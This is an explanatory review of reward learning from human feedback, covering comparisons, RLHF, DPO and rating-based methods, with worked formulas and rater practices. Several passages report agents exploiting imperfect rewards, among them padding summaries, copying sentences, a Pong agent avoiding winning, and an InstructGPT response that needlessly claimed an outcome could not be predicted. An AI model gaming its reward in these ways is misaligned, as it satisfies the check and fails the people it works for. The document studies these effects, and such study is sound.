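
Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, proved how well an agent can learn if it sees only the total reward of each run. They measured regret, which is the reward the agent misses over K runs compared with an agent that follows the best policy from the start. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per run, whose workings the agent already knows, they found an algorithm whose regret is at most about

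S × A × H × √K

leaving out constants and logarithms. Because the total grows only with √K, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many scored runs.

An agent that receives a reward after every step can achieve a regret of about H√(SAK), which is smaller by a factor of √(SA). With 100 states and 5 actions, that factor is about 22, and making up for it would take 500 times as many runs. The disadvantage may be smaller than this, since Efroni and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm exists. But their algorithm is too slow to run on large problems, and their practical version has a weaker guarantee.

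The proofs assume that every run gets a score and that errors in the scores average out to zero. They show that an agent can, in principle, learn from total scores alone, but no human could score every run of a modern agent.

### Comparing short clips

Scoring a whole run means watching it to the end, which takes minutes for many video games. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues built a system that instead showed raters two clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better rather than asking for a score. Raters could also call a tie or press "can't tell", which discarded the pair. They took three to five seconds per answer on average.

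Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and worked from short instructions. For the simulated walker, they had to choose the clip in which the middle of the robot moved further right or, if the clips were about equal, the one in which it was higher. Before rating clips of an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes, because a clip of an unfamiliar game is hard to interpret.

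Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer rose in proportion to clip length, so the team used the shortest clips for which this held. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier projects in which people compared whole runs, in less than ten times the human time and on much harder tasks.

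### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from these choices, the reward model uses a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards of clips A and B, each added up over the whole clip, then

P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose the reward model gives clip A a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

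Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ_A × ln P(A preferred) + μ_B × ln P(B preferred)]

If the person chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. If they chose B, the values are swapped, and for a tie both are 0.5. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 for a choice of A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 for a choice of B. A choice of B therefore changes the model more, raising the predicted rewards in clip B and lowering those in clip A. Over many comparisons, what preferred clips have in common ends up with high rewards, as it does when regression divides up scores.

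Only the difference between the totals affects the probability. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons don't fix the overall level of the rewards. This matters if a run can end early, because adding a constant to every reward makes long runs more attractive. Christiano and colleagues set the average predicted reward to zero and stopped runs from ending early when the robot fell. They said they made the second change because early endings would give the agent a hint about the task.

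They also allowed for raters' mistakes. Under the plain formula, if A's total is 10 points higher than B's, the chance that a person picks B is about 1 in 22,000, so one careless key press would produce a very large loss. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of either answer never falls below 5%.

### Choosing the questions and closing the loop

They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, and averaged the predictions after putting them on a common scale. The models' predictions tend to be similar for familiar behaviour and differ for unfamiliar behaviour. Before each batch of questions, the system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the predictions differed most. For example, a pair went to a rater if the models predicted a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of a person preferring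 clip A, but probably didn't if all three predicted 70%.

Measuring uncertainty this way takes less computation than using a Gaussian process, and it works with neural networks that take in raw images. But the models can also disagree about a pair because it is confusing, and then the rater may not know the answer either. In some of their tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

For the robots, raters made the first quarter of their comparisons on clips of an untrained policy. They made the rest while the policy and the reward models were training, at a rate that fell as training went on. Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning. In *Pong*, a table tennis game, some of the agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what winning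 involves, and no later comparisons corrected it.

### What the comparisons achieved

| Task | Comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Up to about an hour each | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | About five hours each | From failure to better than the true reward |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Under an hour | Repeated flips, landing upright |
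| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Under an hour | Learned |
| Racing game, staying level with other cars | About 1,300 | About an hour | Worked for much of each run |

For the robots, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as a program's error-free comparisons to equally useful, except on the task with a four-legged robot called *Ant*, where they were more useful. Raters on that task were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided it better than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward function. Agents trained on 1,400 comparisons from a program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, so the agent was rewarded sooner.

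The Atari results varied far more. In the racing game *Enduro*, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom scores. Raters preferred clips in which the agent was catching up to other cars, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the score. In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Agents playing *Breakout* and *Space Invaders* improved a great deal but did worse than agents trained on the score, even with error-free comparisons.

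Each result with human raters comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be luck. The researchers themselves rated two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The backflip is still the most persuasive result, because it had no programmed reward function and an hour of human rating was enough to train it.

The claim that computing already cost about as much as paying the raters comes from the Atari experiments, where each agent trained for about a day on a rented machine with one GPU. This comparison doesn't include the time people spent writing instructions, scheduling contractors and answering their questions.

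### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them, especially for robot movements. They report this as their experience and give no measurements.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether a reward model learns better from scores or from comparisons. A program gave the model either the exact total reward of each clip or only the better clip of each pair. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better even though they contain less information, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which made the exact totals hard to fit. In the Atari games, where rewards were reduced to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

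Because a program gave the scores, the test didn't measure how consistently humans rate. It also didn't include a bounded scale such as 1 to 5, which would have avoided the extreme numbers. Daniel and colleagues had considered much the same choice three years earlier and picked scores, partly because a number lets a rater express a strong preference. Later researchers returned to the question with human raters and better ways of fitting ratings.

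### Later methods that need fewer comparisons

Christiano and colleagues expected little benefit from further savings, but others kept looking for them. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues added demonstrations, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The agent first imitated a person. The reward model then treated the person's behaviour as better than the agent's, which gave it extra comparisons without more questions. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) combined comparisons with the kind of model that had worked for robot grasps. In a user study, the model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy when an algorithm picked the questions and 62% when the questions were random.

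*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made two changes to the training loop. The first was to have the agent explore for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this step, the early questions are often wasted, because an untrained robot only twitches and neither clip is better than the other. After exploration, the first clips show a variety of movements that a person can judge.

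The second change lets the agent reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used algorithms that learn from recent behaviour and then discard it, because old rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE keeps all the agent's experience and recalculates all the stored rewards after each update to the reward model.

After a program answered 1,400 questions, PEBBLE agents did as well on three walking and running tasks as agents that used the same learning algorithm with the true reward. A version of the 2017 method couldn't match its own true-reward counterpart even with 2,100 answers. Asking about uncertain pairs helped with a four-legged robot but made no difference on the two simpler tasks.

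Lee and colleagues also answered the questions themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Both teams rated their own systems, and the evidence is a video, so the eighteenfold reduction is only a rough indication. A simulated walker had earned top scores under its hand-written reward function by hopping on one leg. After Lee and colleagues corrected it with 200 comparisons, it walked on both legs.

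*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds training examples to PEBBLE without asking people more questions. If nobody has compared two clips, but the reward model gives at least a 99% probability that a person would prefer one of them (99.9% on some tasks), the system treats that prediction as a person's answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 99% corresponds to a difference of 4.6 between the clips' total predicted rewards. The system also makes new examples from real answers by trimming both clips to a shorter length, on the assumption that the person would still prefer the same one.

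On a robot manipulation task with a few hundred comparisons, SURF agents succeeded almost 100% of the time and PEBBLE agents about 50%. However, a program with access to the true reward answered all the questions, and both techniques are riskier when people answer them. A reward model that has learned a rater's mistake can assign high confidence to it and then produce many more examples of the same mistake. And if a person rejected a clip because the robot stumbled in the last few frames, trimming may remove the stumble while the clip is still labelled as rejected.

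Park and colleagues mention summarizing books as an example of a task whose reward function is hard to write. By then, other researchers were already training language models on human comparisons of summaries. A rater has to read a whole summary, rather than watch a two-second clip, and may also have to read the book to know whether the summary is accurate.

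## 2019 to 2023: paid raters train language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Christiano and colleagues, 2019) applied the method that had trained Atari players and simulated robots to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Over the next four years, the rating work changed more than the algorithm did. Training an Atari agent had taken about five hours of rating. By 2020, training a model to summarize short posts took thousands of hours, and OpenAI was giving raters paid training, monitoring their answers and firing those who did worst.

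### A response as a trajectory

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The policy is the language model itself, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 for GPT-2). The trajectory is the prompt and the finished response.

The language model receives its reward once, after the last token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set the discount factor to 1, so the reward for a 48-token summary counts in full for its first token. One false statement lowers the reward for the whole summary, which is the same credit assignment problem as the walker's fall. After each token, a second network, the critic, predicts the reward for the finished response. If a token lowers that prediction, the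 algorithm makes the token less likely.

### The pipeline

In the standard pipeline, people first write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by supervised learning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts with written responses to begin turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, stopped collecting written examples for Meta's chat model at 27,540. By then the model's own responses were often as good as the ones people wrote, so they had raters compare responses instead.

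For the comparisons, raters see two or more responses to the same prompt and choose between them. These judgements train the reward model, which begins as a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. It uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as for video clips:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

r₁ is the score of the response the rater preferred, and r₂ is the score of the other. The copy already contains a lot of information about language, so the comparisons only have to add information about what people like.

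In the last step, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, without any human labels.

The policy doesn't simply maximise the reward model's score. It also pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

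R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

For a prompt x and response y, r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would write it. β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model.

Suppose β is 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their main models. A clear summary scores 2, and the policy is 1,000 times as likely to write it as the starting model. The penalty is 0.05 × ln 1,000 = 0.35, which leaves a reward of 1.65. A string of nonsense scores 3, but the policy would have to become a million billion times as likely as the starting model to write it. The penalty would then be 0.05 × 34.5 = 1.73, leaving a reward of 1.27, which is lower than the clear summary's.

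The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model's scores are reliable. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and rewarded GPT-2 with an automatic measure of positive sentiment, it wrote things like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty also stops the policy from settling on a single response. It reduces overoptimization but does not always prevent it.

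### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning is the most awkward part of the pipeline to run. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without reinforcement learning or a reward model.

The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the policy π* that would maximise the penalised reward above. There is an exact formula for it, which Ziegler and colleagues had already used to check how close their training came to the optimum:

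π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best policy takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward responses. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. There are far too many responses to calculate it, but rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₂ the rejected one, this leaves

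loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − β ln(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)))

The language model computes the probabilities in this formula directly. At the start of training π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ is 50%. With β at 0.1, raising the prediction to 73% requires making y₁ about 22,000 times more likely relative to y₂. For a response of 100 tokens, that means making each token only about 10% more likely.

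In the original experiments, DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based methods with almost no tuning. It saves computing and engineering work, but raters still have to supply the comparisons. DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, so it loses the advantage of a reward model that can score responses to thousands of prompts nobody has rated. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well DPO-trained policies handle unfamiliar prompts compared with policies trained on an explicit reward model.

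### Four projects

| Study | Raters | Judgements | Agreement between raters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Freelancers working for Scale AI, number not given | Best of four responses: 5,000 for each writing style, 60,000 for each kind of summary | 38% for happy text, 46% for Reddit summaries (chance is 25%) | Changed the style of writing; summaries mostly copied |
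| Stiennon and colleagues | At least 36 | 64,832 comparisons | 72% (chance is 50%) | Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses for 33,207 prompts | 73% | Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time |
| Touvron and colleagues | A pool that grew over time | 1,418,091 comparisons | 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect | Roughly level with ChatGPT |

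The last agreement figure comes from the final evaluation, not the training comparisons. In that evaluation, three people rated each pair of responses on a seven-point scale.

### 2019: raters reward copying

Ziegler and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a happy or a vividly descriptive style. When the model was trained on 5,000 judgements for each style, raters preferred its continuations to those of the original model 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 judgements made no clear difference.

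The summarization model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, but liked them slightly less than those of a program that always copied the first three sentences. The guidelines told raters to mark down inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is nearly always accurate, and a rater in a hurry can check whether a sentence was copied much faster than whether it is true. The researchers checked 60 of the model's summaries and found 55 accurate, compared with 27 of 60 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

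Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the ratings, which was hard to control because raters were judging the policy's output while it was still training. By the time Scale AI, a data-labelling company, identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The researchers recommended collecting judgements in large batches instead, with time to check each batch.

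In one training run, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to produce text that raters would mark lowest. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, which kept the model writing natural English. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, just as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

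### 2020: closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches and supervised the raters much more closely. New raters did paid practice comparisons, and after some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue. The others were paid by the hour so that they had no reason to rush. They could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

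For each comparison, raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would not notice. The raters then read the post and marked their choice on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare raters.

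On one set of summaries, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Some pairs are hard to judge. One pair summarised a woman's account of her anxiety about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. The first summary covered most of her worries but got a detail wrong, and the second was accurate but left out nearly everything. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. When researchers discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement therefore came from oversights or unclear standards more than from taste.

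Combining three people's answers to the same comparison raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. It also tripled the work, so the researchers collected a single answer for most comparisons and used the time saved to collect more comparisons. Discarding answers from the least reliable raters didn't improve the reward model, and discarding answers that raters were unsure about made it worse.

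Stiennon and colleagues report that the work took "thousands of labeler hours". Even 2,000 hours would average nearly two minutes per comparison, whereas raters took three to five seconds to compare two video clips.

Raters preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 65% even after an adjustment for its longer summaries. It also summarized news articles well, though it had been trained only on Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have people spend as many hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate as raters spent comparing summaries, so the experiment doesn't show which is the better use of time.

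### 2022: from summaries to any request

InstructGPT's raters had to judge responses to almost anything OpenAI's customers might type, from requests for stories to questions about code. Some prompts involved sensitive subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants on four things:

- how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of responses
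- how well they wrote responses to sensitive prompts
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive language about

They looked for about 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written responses, but used their judgement to make the final choice. Raters who had not taken the test agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The screening may have found people who were better at spotting harmful text, but there's no sign that it made ratings more consistent.

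Raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. Ranking saves reading time because the rater reads a long prompt only once to judge up to nine responses. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but some follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is already above C. The ranking therefore carries at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent choices. When Ouyang and colleagues treated the pairs as independent and shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking together.

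Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Raters whose judgements were not used in training preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as raters whose judgements were. Training the largest version with PPO took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

The guidelines affected the model's behaviour, sometimes too much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT responded that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because they had told raters to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. They also told raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one they used to judge the policy.

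### 2023: over a million comparisons

For Llama 2, raters wrote their own prompts and chose between responses from two versions of the model. Helpfulness and safety can conflict, as when someone asks how to make a bomb, so Touvron and colleagues gave raters separate instructions for judging each and trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

The comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 and the last 249,356, because new raters kept joining and experienced ones got faster. The last four batches contained more than half of the total. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy was still improving as they added data.

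In the final evaluation, raters compared the largest Llama 2 chat model with ChatGPT on helpfulness. Llama 2 won 36% of the comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the rest. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of how the models compare on harder tasks.

Few such figures are available for other companies' models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons with a 2022 paper, but it found no information on how many the company collected for later models.

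### Why labels age

As the policy trains, it starts to write responses unlike any that raters have judged. Suppose the first summaries are all too short, so raters usually prefer the longer one. The reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then pads its summaries, and the padded summaries get high scores. The old judgements were correct, but they don't cover padded summaries, so raters have to judge some of those too.

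Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 63% of the time, while human raters preferred it 76% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether it helps to collect new judgements during training. They trained summarizers on 60,000 judgements in two ways. One used only judgements of the original model's summaries, while the other also used judgements of the latest summaries from the model being trained. Raters preferred the second model's summaries for about two-thirds of posts and articles. For happy and descriptive writing, the new judgements made no difference, perhaps because a reward model needs very few examples to recognise those styles.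 Results varied a lot between training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Touvron and colleagues report that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes, so for Llama 2 they collected new comparisons of the latest models' responses before each round of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six such rounds for Llama 3. The reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches, probably because DPO adjusts the probabilities of the specific responses in its data, and the current model may rarely write what an old version wrote. Teams that can't afford fresh labels can use public comparisons of other models' responses. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such data is easier to get and more varied.

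New labels also become less informative to the reward model as the policy improves, because both responses in a pair tend to be good. In Llama 2's later batches, raters marked far more choices as "negligibly better" or "unsure". The helpfulness reward model predicted raters' choices 81% of the time when one response was significantly better, but only 55% of the time for these near-ties. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, raters agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons and 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries by the same trained policy.

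### Where rating scales survived

Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters for marks from 1 to 10, but dropped the scale because it made good raters hard to tell from bad ones. Two careful raters could use the scale quite differently, and when most honest marks were 7s and 8s, someone who gave those marks without reading could pass the checks. Raters also adjusted their standards as the policy's output changed, so the meaning of a mark drifted over time.

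Marks remained useful for evaluation, where absolute quality matters. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 4 and a 7 meant. A summary with any statement that wasn't in the original post could get at most 5 for accuracy. Raters gave a 7 for overall quality to 45% of the summaries from the larger feedback-trained model and to 23% of those written by humans. Touvron and colleagues used seven-point marks to check their reward models, and found that the predicted rewards rose with the marks even though the models had been trained only on comparisons.

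They also put a scale into the comparisons themselves. Raters marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, and the reward model's loss included a margin m that depended on the answer:

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂ − m)

In one version, the margin m was 1 when raters judged one response "significantly better", and ⅔, ⅓ and 0 for progressively weaker preferences. A larger margin required the model to put the two scores further apart. These margins raised the helpfulness model's accuracy from 62.5% to 63.0% overall, and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs. Margins three times as large added another 0.3 points on the clearest pairs but lowered accuracy on the closest ones.

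## 2023 to 2026: ordered rating classes for single trajectories

Ziegler and colleagues abandoned ratings from 1 to 10 partly because two careful raters could use the scale quite differently. White and colleagues' rating-based reinforcement learning, developed in 2023 for simulated robots, allows for such differences. The algorithm uses each rater's habits to estimate how good a clip has to be for that rater to place it in each rating class.

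### From classes to rewards

The reward model predicts a reward for every step of a clip and adds these up, with later steps discounted, to get a predicted return R̂. The raw totals could be on any scale, so the algorithm converts them to numbers between 0 and 1:

R̃ = (R̂ − lowest R̂) / (highest R̂ − lowest R̂)

The lowest and highest values come from all the clips rated so far. If predicted returns run from −3 to 7, a clip with a return of 2 gets (2 + 3) / 10 = 0.5.

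The algorithm then sets boundaries between the classes so that the model puts as many clips in each class as the rater did. Suppose a rater has judged ten clips and called four bad, three neutral and three good. Sorted by normalised return, the clips are

0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.36 | 0.44, 0.50, 0.66 | 0.74, 0.90, 1

The first boundary goes halfway between the fourth and fifth clips, at 0.4, and the second halfway between the seventh and eighth, at 0.7. For a harsher rater who called eight of these clips bad, the first boundary would be at 0.82. The four clips with the lowest returns need not be the four that the rater called bad, because this step matches only the numbers. Getting the right clips into each class is the job of the loss function, which needs a probability for each class i:

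Q(i) = exp(−k(R̃ − Bᵢ)(R̃ − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(R̃ − Bⱼ)(R̃ − Bⱼ₊₁))

Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the lower and upper boundaries of class i, and k expresses how consistent the rater is. The product of the two brackets is negative only when the return lies between the boundaries, so that class gets the highest probability. For the clip with a return of 0.5, and with k = 30:

| Class | Boundaries | Exponent | exp | Probability |
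|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 and 0.4 | −30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = −1.5 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Neutral | 0.4 and 0.7 | −30 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.6 | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| Good | 0.7 and 1 | −30 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The loss is the same cross-entropy that comparisons use, but with more than two possible answers. For each clip it is −ln Q(c), where c is the class the rater chose. For this clip, the loss is 0.14 if the rater chose "neutral", 2.24 if they chose "bad" and 3.74 if they chose "good". Training would lower the predicted rewards in the clip after a "bad" rating and raise them after a "good" one.

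Normalising the returns discards some of what the rater reported. If every clip so far is terrible, the model still gives the best a 1 and the worst a 0. But the ratings still order clips across the whole dataset. A clip rated good on Monday should have a higher return than every clip rated bad on Tuesday, even though nobody has compared them directly.

The user has to choose k. *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rose, White and colleagues, 2025) tested values from 0.1 to 10 with a program as the rater and recommends a value near 1. This is surprisingly low, because the program made no mistakes, yet at k = 1 the three probabilities in the example are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.31, as if the rater were choosing almost at random. A low k may help because the loss keeps pushing clips apart after the model has classified them correctly. The differences between values of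 k were small for a simulated walker and hard to distinguish from chance for a four-legged robot.

Rose and colleagues also tried measuring how far a return is from the middle of a class instead of from its boundaries. The two formulas give identical probabilities when all the classes are equally wide. Otherwise, the original formula favours the wider ones.

### Twenty people and two classes

White and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Seven trained Cheetah, a two-legged runner, seven trained Swimmer, which moves like a snake, and six taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing pairs of such clips, in random order, with a ten-minute break in between. The agents learned while people answered, then continued training without further human input.

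On Cheetah, ratings and comparisons gave similar results on average. One person's ratings led to a final score below −10, while every other run ended above zero and usually above 20. On Swimmer, ratings did somewhat better. Hopper learned the backflip from both ratings and comparisons, and the researchers thought the best flip learned from ratings looked more like what they wanted. Ratings were consistently ahead among the three most successful participants on each of Cheetah and Swimmer, but because these people were picked by their results, it is hard to know how much of that lead was luck.

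The clearest difference was in speed. Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute (4.3 seconds each) but only 8.7 comparisons (6.9 seconds each), so half an hour produced about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. But Christiano and colleagues' contractors compared clips about as fast as these participants rated them, so the time depends a good deal on the clips and on how experienced the raters are.

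In a questionnaire, participants described comparing as more demanding and discouraging than rating, and felt they had done the task better when they rated. They were evenly split on which they liked more. One participant preferred comparing because it was more challenging.

All the participants used only two rating classes, good and bad. Like a comparison, a two-class rating carries at most one bit, so the study doesn't test the claim that ratings carry more information than comparisons.

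### How many classes

One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales of two to eight classes, with three training runs for each scale. Agents trained on three to seven classes did better than those trained on two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that raters become inconsistent when there are too many classes for them to say what each one means. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one robot and one rater, who already knew the method well.

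Extra classes sometimes make learning worse even when a program does the rating, so human inconsistency can't be the whole explanation. In White and colleagues' simulated tests, a walker learned better with more classes, but a four-legged robot learned worse. Wu, White and colleagues found the same pattern over ten runs per setting in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Going from three classes to six raised the walker's average score from 633 to 798 but lowered the four-legged robot's from 454 to 200.

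Class imbalance probably caused the poor results with many classes, and Rose and colleagues also blame it. An untrained robot mostly falls over or twitches, so nearly all the early clips are bad and some classes are almost empty. If 95 of every 100 clips are bad, a two-class rating carries only 0.29 bits of information on average. The imbalance can return later in training, once most clips are good. The program's scale made it worse by dividing the highest possible reward into equal steps, because a robot that can barely stand never gets past the first few. A person might draw finer distinctions among the bad clips.

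Wu and colleagues also use the low-rated clips in training the policy, adding a term that pushes it away from the behaviour in every class except the top one. The push is strongest for the lowest class and halves with each step up the scale. They tested the method with three to six classes on six tasks, and it beat the original method in 22 of the 24 combinations. The largest gain, 226% for the four-legged robot with five classes, is probably a mistake, because the reported score of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the walker's score with four classes.

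Another variant, *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025), adds a regression loss, arguing that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes. In White's formula, however, the order does affect the loss, because the class boundaries are ordered. With the boundaries from the example, a clip with a return of 0.1 has a loss of 6.3 if the rater called it neutral and 17.1 if the rater called it good. Regression may still help by using the distances between ratings, but it has to assume that those distances are meaningful.

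### Ranks instead of boundaries

Two clips that a rater calls neutral may still differ in quality. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that the earlier loss treats such clips almost as if they were equally good. In the example, the probability of "neutral" is highest when the return is about 0.55, in the middle of the class. The loss therefore pulls every neutral clip's return towards that value, even when it is already well inside the class boundaries.

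Kharyal and colleagues argue that each class has a pull of this kind towards its midpoint, but for the top and bottom classes the formula pulls towards the ends of the scale. For example, a return of 0.85, the midpoint of "good", gives that class a probability of 0.94, while a return of 1 gives it more than 0.99. Their main objection still holds, because the formula squeezes clips in the same class together whether or not the rater thinks they are equally good. Even the reward function the rater has in mind may not minimise the loss.

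Their method, R4 (Ranked Return Regression for RL), has no boundaries. It draws one clip at random from each class, ranks these clips by predicted return, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

loss = (1/n) × Σ (rank − rating)²

Here n is the number of classes, and both ranks and ratings start at 0. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is

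[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3

Once the first clip's predicted return is higher than the third's, the ranks match the ratings and the loss is zero, no matter how far apart the returns are.

Ordinary ranks can't be used to train a network because a slight change in a predicted return usually leaves its rank the same, which gives no gradient for adjusting the network. R4 uses soft ranks, which can take in-between values such as 0.8 and change gradually as two returns get close. The user has to choose how much smoothing to apply, since too little leaves no useful gradient and too much stops the ranks from reflecting the order of the returns. On a pole-balancing task, 83% of runs succeeded across a fairly wide range of settings.

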